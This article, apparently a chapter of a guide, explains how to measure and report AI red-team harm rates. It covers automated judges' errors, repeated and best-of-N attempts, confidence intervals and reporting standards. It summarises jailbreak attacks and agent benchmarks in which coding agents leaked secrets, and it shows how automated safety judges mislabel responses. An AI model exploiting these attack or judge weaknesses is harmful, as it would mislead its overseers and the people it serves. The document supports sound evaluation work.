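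The company might try to estimate the judge's specificity by having people read 100 harmless responses and check whether the judge flagged any. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 would flag none of them 90% of the time, but so would a judge with a specificity of 0.99 37% of the time, and one with 0.98 13% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). A clean result is therefore consistent with all three rows of the table. To rule out a specificity of 0.98 with the usual 95% confidence, the company would need about 150 harmless responses without an error, and to rule out 0.99 it would need about 300. Even a larger check of this kind wouldn't measure sensitivity, because harmless responses can't show how often the judge misses harmful ones.

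Reading the 20 flagged responses would be quicker and tell the company more. The company would find about ten genuine cases in the first row, none in the second and about 19 in the third, but it would not learn how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

Judge errors can push a harm rate in either direction. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 4.8% and too low when it is above. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in language models, compared its judge with human experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so the paper called its attack success rates conservative lower bounds. That was probably right for this sample, because roughly seven in ten of the responses were harmful. But on a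 test with a true harm rate of 2%, a judge with the same error rates would report about 15%.

The study's table gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 responses, which makes the judge look more accurate than it was. Specificity depends on the share of *harmless* responses that the judge flagged, and sensitivity on the share of *harmful* ones that it missed. Calculated from the study's other figures, both shares are about 13%. A report should therefore give all four counts (harmful and harmless responses, flagged and unflagged) so that readers can calculate the rates they need.

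### When one judge scores two models

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true harm rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The observed rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The first result follows if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on that system's responses:

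0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

On the second system it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The average of sensitivity and specificity is 0.80 in both cases. But the judge misses more harmful responses from one system and wrongly flags more harmless responses from the other, so a reader would conclude that the second system is much less safe.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. The type of attack can also affect which errors judges make. Some attacks append gibberish that may make a model produce nonsense, and judges sometimes count nonsense as a success. One research team found that its judge had flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text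 marker.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can fail for the same reason. It assumes that the judge is as sensitive and specific on the test responses as it was on the human-labelled responses used to measure its errors. If so, the labelled responses can have a quite different harm rate from the test responses, which Lee and colleagues present as the method's main advantage. A company could then measure its judge's errors once and reuse the result. However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of a response may affect the judge and break the assumption.

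*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting a judge's scores can make a wrong result worse. It compares two models on biology questions with known answers, so it measures accuracy rather than harm, but the statistics are the same. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

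The reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. In Fiedler's biology test, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the judge was better and its J did not differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference where there was almost none. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models only as warning signs, since good values do not prove that the corrected figure is right.

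An alternative called prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. People label a random sample of the test responses, and the tester subtracts the human rate in that sample from the judge's rate in the same sample. The tester then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the full test. If the invented company labelled 200 random responses, of which the judge flagged four and people flagged three, the judge's rate would be half a percentage point too high, and the corrected rate would be 1.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a random sample this method gives less variable estimates than Rogan-Gladen. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of five.

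Lee and colleagues, who prefer Rogan-Gladen, disagree with Chen and colleagues mostly about where the labels come from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in the test, which matters to a company that wants to reuse old labels. A company reporting a harm rate for a new model should label some of that model's own responses, and then prediction-powered inference looks like the better choice.

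Both methods still require human labels. Uncertainty about the judge adds to the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts, which the next section covers, and it can be the larger of the two. For the first row of the table, with a specificity of 0.99 measured on 100 harmless responses, those 100 labels contribute about five times as much variance to the corrected rate as the 1,000 test responses do, by Lee and colleagues' formula, so running another 10,000 prompts would barely help. By the same formula, most of the labels should go to harmless responses when harm is rare. The best ratio for this judge is roughly eleven harmless to one harmful.

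### Are automated judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that language-model judges do little better than chance, on average, when scoring attacks on other models. If that were true of red-team tests in general, most automated harm rates would be worthless, and no correction could fix them.

The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to four open models, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

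They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the cutoff didn't help much. Polling several judges didn't either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

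The "close to a coin flip" result depends on how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only those that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have cost a lot and revealed little. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it removes the easy ones, on which judges do well. Wan and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. OpenAI Moderation was right about 92% of their 1,040 responses, but only roughly 35% of the 122 that at least one of the eight judges had flagged. (The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI Moderation, since the 122 include all of its own false alarms.) The coin-flip result therefore describes performance on a balanced set of responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, not how often a judge errs over a whole test.

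The finding about false alarms is more worrying. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance and didn't require the instructions to work. That share depends on the mix of attacks, so it isn't a general figure for StrongREJECT, but it shows that most of the "successes" in an automated test can be false alarms. The risk is greatest with an attack like Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, because the judge is likely to flag at least one by mistake. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack before correction and the least successful afterwards.

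The researchers correct the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but does not account for missed harm, which the study could not measure because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT left unflagged. In the last row of the invented company's table, precision is about 95%, so the method would turn 2% into 1.9% when the true rate is 3.8%. The method can also understate the success of attacks that produce several flagged responses to the same request. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 71% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason.

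The paper also contains inconsistent numbers. It gives the size of the dataset as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The first is probably right, since it equals the sum of the two batches of labels. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It reports that keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the judges' accuracy to 70%, but gives the starting accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. These errors don't overturn the main findings, but anyone quoting a precise figure should recalculate it from the data, which the researchers have released.

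### How to validate a judge

A company that wants others to trust its harm rate should have people label some of the test responses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that most practitioners trust human judgment more than automated judges but lack standards for choosing labellers and designing the checks. One hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others relied on students or collaborators. The studies above still suggest a workable procedure.

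The sample has to include both flagged and unflagged responses, chosen at random within each group. The invented company could label all 20 flagged responses and 200 of the 980 unflagged ones. Suppose the labellers confirm 12 of the 20 as harmful and find one harmful response among the 200. The company labelled about a fifth of the unflagged responses, so that one harmful response represents about five (980/200 = 4.9). The estimated total is 12 + 4.9 = 16.9 harmful responses out of 1,000, or 1.7%.

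The same weighting applies to the judge's error rates. The company read every flagged response but only a fifth of the others, so the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it caught, is 12/16.9, or 71%. Without weighting, it would be 12 of the 13 harmful responses in the sample, or 92%. The 71% is uncertain because it depends on the one harmful response found among the 200 unflagged responses the company read. That finding is compatible with anything from one to about 25 harmful responses among all 980 unflagged ones, which would put the harm rate between 1.3% and 3.7%. A company that needs a tighter range has to read more of the unflagged responses.

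The tester should mix flagged and unflagged responses and hide from the labellers which ones the judge flagged and which company's model wrote each one, because knowing either may influence their labels. The labellers should see the original request, because a response can look more or less harmful without it, and they should apply the written criterion that the harm rate is meant to measure.

Human labellers also need to know the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Human checks are therefore most valuable on topics where untrained labellers are also likely to make mistakes. A report should describe the labellers' relevant expertise.

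At least two people should label each response independently, and the report should give their level of agreement as measured before they discuss any differences. It should include kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because two people who each flagged 2% of responses at random would agree 96% of the time, with a kappa of about zero. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Even qualified people disagree about difficult cases, as the clinicians who assessed OpenAI's models did, and a low kappa may mean that the criterion is vague rather than that the labellers are careless. In that case the company should rewrite the criterion and label the sample again. If the disagreement persists, it can report the harm rate twice, counting the disputed responses first as harmful and then as harmless.

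Finally, the company should report the judge's errors separately for each model and each type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, and preferably for each kind of harm as well. This can quickly require a lot more data. With only 20 flagged responses split among several attacks, some groups will contain one or two harmful responses, too few to estimate sensitivity. The company can then run more prompts in those groups or, as Fiedler advises when a judge's error rates look doubtful, make a weaker claim. For example, it might report the overall rate and say that it can't tell whether one attack works better than another.

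Validation applies only to the judge that the company tested. Changing the judge model's version, prompt or cutoff can change its error rates, so the report should specify all three. The company can test a changed judge on responses that people have already labelled, without paying for new labels. But when the model being red-teamed changes, people need to label some of the new model's responses.

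## Attempts, reruns and sample size

If the invented company sent its 1,000 prompts to the same model a second time, it would probably not get exactly 20 harmful responses again, and some of them would come from different prompts. How much the results change depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts, which the company can't learn from a single response to each prompt.

### Why the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time

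A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A reply that begins with "Sure" may go on to answer a request that the model usually refuses. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks improbable ones more often. Testers who repeat a test usually change the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the random choices differ between runs.

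Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's responses fully repeatable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, repeating each request five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The likely reason is rounding error, because chips process many requests together and tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token is most probable.

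The automated judge can also label identical responses differently. Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 of the prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge's labels differed.

### One attempt and many

The one-attempt rate is the harm rate when each prompt gets a single response. The any-of-K rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of K responses is harmful. If a prompt has a probability *p* of producing a harmful response each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all K responses are harmless is (1 − *p*)^K. Therefore

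chance of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

The invented company's 2% is a one-attempt rate, and it is compatible with very different any-of-K rates:

| How the failures are spread | One attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One prompt in 5 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One prompt in 25 fails half the time, the rest never | 2% | 4% | 4% |
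| One prompt in 50 always fails, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the first row, someone who tries 50 times will usually succeed with any prompt on the list, while in the last row repeated attempts make no difference. A test with one response per prompt would find about 20 failures in each of the four cases, so a report needs to give the number of responses to each prompt and how many of them were harmful.

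In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) publish counts of this kind for coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs. They gave 11 models 212 risky tasks, four times each, under up to five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Programs rather than language models then checked whether harm had occurred, for example whether a secret had reached an outside server. The researchers counted only tasks whose harmless version the agent could reliably complete.

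For Claude Opus 4.8, this left 769 combinations of task and harness. The agent caused harm in none of the four runs for 574 of them, in all four runs for 103, and in one to three runs for 92. Its one-attempt rate was 19.1% and its any-of-4 rate was 25.4%. If every combination had the same 19.1% risk, the any-of-4 rate would have been 57%. Most of these failures were therefore consistent, which puts the agent closer to the bottom of the table above than to the top.

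The choice of K can also change which model looks safer. In the same data, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max had nearly equal one-attempt rates, 59.9% and 59.0%. Over four attempts GPT-5.5 reached 67.4% and Qwen3.7-Max 73.8%, because Qwen's failures were spread over more tasks. (The two models did not run on exactly the same set of tasks and harnesses.)

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had 392 responses per prompt and the second had one. As with the two invented companies earlier, the gap may be due more to the number of attempts than to the quality of the methods.

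They also repeated prompts without altering them. With 50 tries per prompt at a high temperature, Llama 2 7B gave at least one response scored as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the prompts were also the harmless ones described earlier, and a judge's false alarms accumulate over 50 tries. But the earlier study's attack rates have the same two problems, so the result is still a good reason to check whether an attack does better than plain repetition.

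In a third experiment, the same team collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts failed less often, while others that had almost never failed began to fail occasionally. A company that tested each prompt once could honestly report that temperature made no difference, even though it made a large difference to an attacker who could retry each prompt many times.

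A tester who has run each prompt *m* times can calculate the any-of-K rate for every K up to *m*. A prompt that failed in one of four runs appears in half of the possible pairs of runs, so it adds 0.5 to the count for two attempts. Larger values of K require extrapolation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the prompts' individual failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from *n* attempts per prompt and predict the rate for a larger number N:

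any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-*n* rate) × (*n*/N)^α.

The exponent α depends on how many prompts have failure rates close to zero. Suppose that 30% of prompts have failed at least once in 100 attempts. With α = 0.4 the formula predicts 72% after 1,000 attempts, and with α = 0.1 it predicts 44%. To predict the rate after more attempts, the tester therefore needs to know how often each prompt failed as well as the rate after 100 attempts.

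According to the paper's abstract, predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, missed by 1.66 percentage points on average (the introduction gives 1.25), against 12.04 for a simpler method. The method uses a beta distribution, which gives the model some chance of failing on every prompt, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the model will never fail on some prompts, the prediction will eventually be too high. The method also covers only independent attempts, whereas a human attacker learns from each refusal.

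Which K to report depends on the threat model. The one-attempt rate suits ordinary users, who mostly ask once. For an attacker who can automate requests, the company should report the any-of-K rate, with K set to a number of attempts that such a person could make, and state K beside the figure.

### The margin of error for 20 failures in 1,000

A different sample of 1,000 similar prompts would give a somewhat different harm rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For the invented report, the calculation starts with the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

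√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

For a measured harm rate of 2% on 1,000 prompts, the textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.1% to 2.9%. This works badly for rare events because the standard error depends on the unknown true rate. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that would put the measured 2% within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that true rate. If the true rate were 1.3%, the standard error would be 0.36 points, and 2% would be just under 1.96 standard errors too high. It would be about as many standard errors too low if the true rate were 3.1%, so the interval is 1.3% to 3.1%. This assumes a perfect judge and independent prompts drawn from the population of interest, so the real uncertainty is larger.

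Prompts are often not independent. Suppose the invented company wrote 100 templates and made ten variants of each by changing names and details. A model that answers one variant of a template will probably answer others. Statisticians measure this with the correlation within a template, which is 0 if the model fails on each variant independently and 1 if it always fails or passes them all together. At a correlation of 0.5 and a harm rate of 2%, a model that fails on one variant has a 51% chance of failing on another variant of the same template (0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98).

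The design effect states how much this clustering increases the variance:

1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

The 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 2% in 182 prompts is about 0.7% to 5.2%. The company's percentage is unchanged, but the highest plausible rate is now about seven times the lowest.

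Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this correction but warns against trusting it too far. The design effect is an approximation, and some intervals, such as the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, require a whole number of independent trials. A report should therefore give both the interval for the raw counts and one from a statistical model that handles clustering directly. Testers should estimate the correlation from the test's own results. It is close to zero if the 20 harmful responses came from 20 different templates, and close to one if they came from all ten variants of two templates.

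Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between four and 20 responses could have been harmful, for a rate per response of 0.2% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate that a user would experience.

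Comparing two models takes more prompts than measuring one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 prompts per model, using the usual two-sided test. With 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set, the chance is 23% even with a more lenient one-sided test. These figures treat the two models' results as separate samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can compare their results on each one, which usually takes fewer prompts.

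### What studies that repeat safety tests have found

In Larsen's experiment, responses were labelled as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 responses, depending on the model. With only two labels, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 25% to 18% when partial compliance counted as harmful, and to 11% when it counted as safe. Across five seeds, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

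The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the groups are rough, but the pattern makes sense if model responses and judges' labels vary most where the harm criterion is vague.

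Larsen also measured how often a single response agrees with the majority label for its prompt. For Llama, the rate was 98.7% at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1 and 92.5% with all temperatures combined. The combined rate rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. He recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy.

This advice is useful for classifying individual prompts, but it doesn't mean that a harm rate from single responses is wrong by 7.5 percentage points. In a given run, some prompts look worse than usual and others look better, so much of the error cancels in the average. The majority label is also a questionable standard for safety. If a prompt gets a harmful response in 8 of 20 runs, its majority label is safe, but users who send it would get a harmful response 40% of the time.

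Studies that repeat an entire test usually find that the overall rate varies less than the individual results. For each of the 11 models in Feng, Xiong and colleagues' test, the standard deviation across the four runs was between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases for AI agents, in 30 categories of risk. Its researchers ran the whole set three times on one agent, and in 27 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one.

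*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports more variation between runs. Its researchers ran 100 adversarial prompts with five seeds on each of six models, and the standard deviation reached 4.8 points. The small number of prompts could explain this, since chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points with 100 prompts, compared with up to 1.6 with 1,000. The paper's other safety rates come from single runs, and the researchers acknowledge that small differences between those rates may be noise.

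Expensive tests are often repeated fewer times. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), researchers ran 50 single-turn requests three times, but ran an adaptive attack only once because of its cost. That attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the base model and on 38% to 60% when the model worked inside various harnesses. One success in 50 has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 10.5%, which is far below 38%, so the finding that harnesses made the model more vulnerable probably holds. A single run could not have shown whether a difference of five percentage points was real.

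Repeated runs also help when comparing versions of a model. Feng, Xiong and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 combinations of task and harness that both could handle. The older model caused harm at least once on 227 combinations where the newer one never did, and the reverse was true of only seven. On another 176 combinations, both models caused harm at least once, but the average share of harmful runs fell from 95% to 77%. An any-of-4 rate does not reflect this second improvement because it counts a task the same whether one run was harmful or all four were.

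### How many reruns to do and which spread to publish

These studies report two kinds of spread. The confidence interval describes how much the rate might differ with other prompts of the same kind. Rerun variance, usually reported as the standard deviation across runs, describes how much the rate changes when the same system gets the same prompts again.

The earlier table of failure patterns shows why a report needs both the variation across reruns and the interval for other prompts of the same kind. If every prompt in the invented test fails 2% of the time, the standard deviation across reruns is 0.44 points, or about four responses. If 2% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, every rerun gives exactly 20 failures and the standard deviation is zero. In both cases, the interval for other prompts is 1.3% to 3.1%. A company could therefore truthfully publish "2%, with no variation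 across ten runs", and many readers would think the figure far more certain than it is.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) reports three runs of 128 cases and states that the standard deviation across runs is not the standard error of the combined average. *Membrane* (2026) reports the two separately, because running the same prompts three times is not equivalent to testing three times as many prompts.

The right interval depends on the distinction that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw in their NIST report between a fixed set of questions and the wider universe of similar ones. The usual standard error is valid for the wider universe but gives too wide an interval for the fixed set. They also propose a more ambitious method, a generalised linear mixed model. It estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and it separates the variation between questions from the variation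 within a question.

NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about logical arguments. These averages don't show that answers to any given question were more consistent on the first set, or that its questions differed more from one another. The method usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. However, NIST demonstrated it on accuracy, and red-team tests often contain many prompts that never produce a failure, so the method has little data for estimating how those prompts differ.

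The same separation shows where to spend a testing budget. With *n* prompts and *m* responses to each,

variance of the harm rate = (variance between prompts)/*n* + (variance within prompts)/(*n* × *m*).

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. Suppose that one prompt in 25 fails half the time and the rest never fail. With 1,000 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Collecting ten responses to each prompt would lower it to 0.33, but spreading the same 10,000 responses over 10,000 different prompts would lower it to 0.14. A company that wants only a one-attempt rate should spend most of its budget on new prompts. A company that also wants to measure rerun variance or how often persistent attackers succeed needs repeated responses.

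For that purpose, five complete runs seem a reasonable minimum. A standard deviation calculated from three run totals is very imprecise, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With five runs the range is from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8. (These ranges are at the 95% level and assume that the run totals follow a normal distribution.)

Results per prompt give a better estimate of the run-to-run spread from the same runs. For a prompt that failed *k* times in *m* runs, the tester calculates *k*(*m* − *k*) / (*m*(*m* − 1)), adds up the results for all prompts, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. The published counts for Claude Opus 4.8 give 0.65 percentage points, close to the reported standard deviation of 0.64. Across all 11 models, the calculated values range from 0.64 to 0.92, and the reported ones from 0.40 to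 1.22. Much of the apparent difference in stability between the models is therefore probably due to chance, because there were only four runs. If the measured spread is much larger than the calculated one, something may have changed between the runs, such as the model version or a safety filter.

The main figure should be the average of all runs, with a confidence interval that accounts for the clusters. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) calculates this interval with a simple method called a bootstrap. A program draws prompts at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test, and keeps all three responses to each prompt together. It calculates the rate, repeats the process 5,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The invented company would draw whole templates instead of single prompts. It should publish the standard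 deviation across runs separately, labelled as a standard deviation, along with the number of prompts that failed zero times, once, twice and so on.

The company should also publish the result of every run, because reporting only the lowest of five would understate the rate. It should count crashed runs separately. *HarnessRisk* excludes empty responses and provider outages so that a broken connection doesn't count as a safe refusal.

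### When no response is harmful

The true harm rate can be above zero even when a test finds no harmful responses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent responses are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the invented company had found no harmful responses to 1,000 independent prompts, it could have said with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%. If its judge caught only half of the harmful responses, the limit would be 0.6%. If the prompts were ten variants each of 100 templates, and the variants of each template always failed or passed together, the company would have only 100 independent results and a limit of 3%.

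Few reports state such a limit, but *Membrane* notes that a guard model could still have a failure rate of up to 1.2% after letting through none of 320 harmful prompts. The rule of three gives 0.9% for the same result, mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

Kaur uses "false certification" to mean an unsafe model passing a test without a failure. To keep the risk of this below 5%, a test needs at least 299 prompts for a model with a harm rate of 1%, and at least 2,995 for a model with a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

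A second measure, the likelihood ratio, compares how well two hypotheses predict a result. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance that all 520 responses are harmless is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower rate, so the ratio is 0.77. A regulator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%, which is very weak grounds for approval.

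The table shows how many prompts each kind of claim requires when every response is harmless. In the rows about odds, the alternative is a model with half the stated harm rate.

| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Risk of false certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

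Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, even a clean test can't halve the odds if the rate in question is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For harms that rare, a company would need other evidence or a more sensitive test.

The paper also compares a clean result with a single failure. When 520 prompts are used to decide between a given rate and half that rate, the two results are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is 0.133%. The clean result is stronger evidence if the higher rate is above 0.133%, and the single failure is stronger if it is below, as in the regulator's case. There, one failure would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, a larger change than the clean result produces.

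When the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at 1%. A test with no failures would be stronger evidence for the lower rate. But a serious failure that someone has found and reproduced still proves that the model can produce the output, even if another test finds no failures.

All these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent. Clustering makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, so the required numbers are minimums. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. That matters less than usual for the calculations, which rest on a 1983 result and are easy to check with a calculator. Kaur's assumed harm rates for current models are less certain, as Kaur acknowledges.

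The independence assumption also determines what counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second would require a fresh start, by a different person or with a different seed. One such trial can still provide strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 harmless responses at a rate of 0.1%. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A company that reports an unsuccessful attack should therefore say how often the same procedure works on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable.

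## What a report must disclose and what it may withhold

After a test, a company has prompts, responses, verdicts and run logs, and it has to decide how much to publish. Several organisations have written standards for reporting AI tests, but none specifically for harm rates, so a tester has to use the parts that apply.

### Existing reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting standard. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its authors work at research and policy groups such as METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and 23 outside experts, some from AI companies, commented on drafts. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared that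 performance with, and how they interpreted the results.

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting its fuller one. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and full credit also requires the number of runs. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. For a test like the invented company's, with an automated judge and no human comparison group, 22 would apply. The published sentence, "harmful in 2% of red-team tests", would earn half a point for giving a summary statistic and nothing for the other 21 criteria.

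STREAM is voluntary, though *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to assess system cards, and a later section covers the results. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. The first version of STREAM is for fixed sets of test questions, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting its requirements is not enough for a red-teaming report, although many of them still apply.

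Most of the criteria on test construction, system configuration and performance also apply to harm rates, but the five on comparison groups mostly don't. Knowing how human experts did helps a reader interpret a capability score, but a harm rate rarely has a human equivalent. The nearest substitute is an older model's rate on the same prompts. The criteria on drawing out the model's abilities need adapting. It makes sense to remove the safeguards when testing for dangerous knowledge, because the tester wants to see the most the model can do, but a company has to leave them on if it wants to tell customers how often they would meet harmful output.

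Two of STREAM's criteria are too lenient for harm rates. A developer gets full credit for its automated judge by giving one measure of agreement with human graders, or by briefly explaining why nobody checked. When only 2% of responses are harmful, a single measure can hide most of the judge's errors, and an explanation can't replace the check. STREAM also requires developers to report how many runs their statistics are based on, but not how many they performed. A developer that ran the same test five times and reported only the best run could still get full credit on that criterion.

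*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, is shorter and covers more kinds of test. It is part of a series by members of an international network of such institutes. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the system and its settings, the limits of the result (including its statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. Expectations for disclosure should rise with the system's risk.

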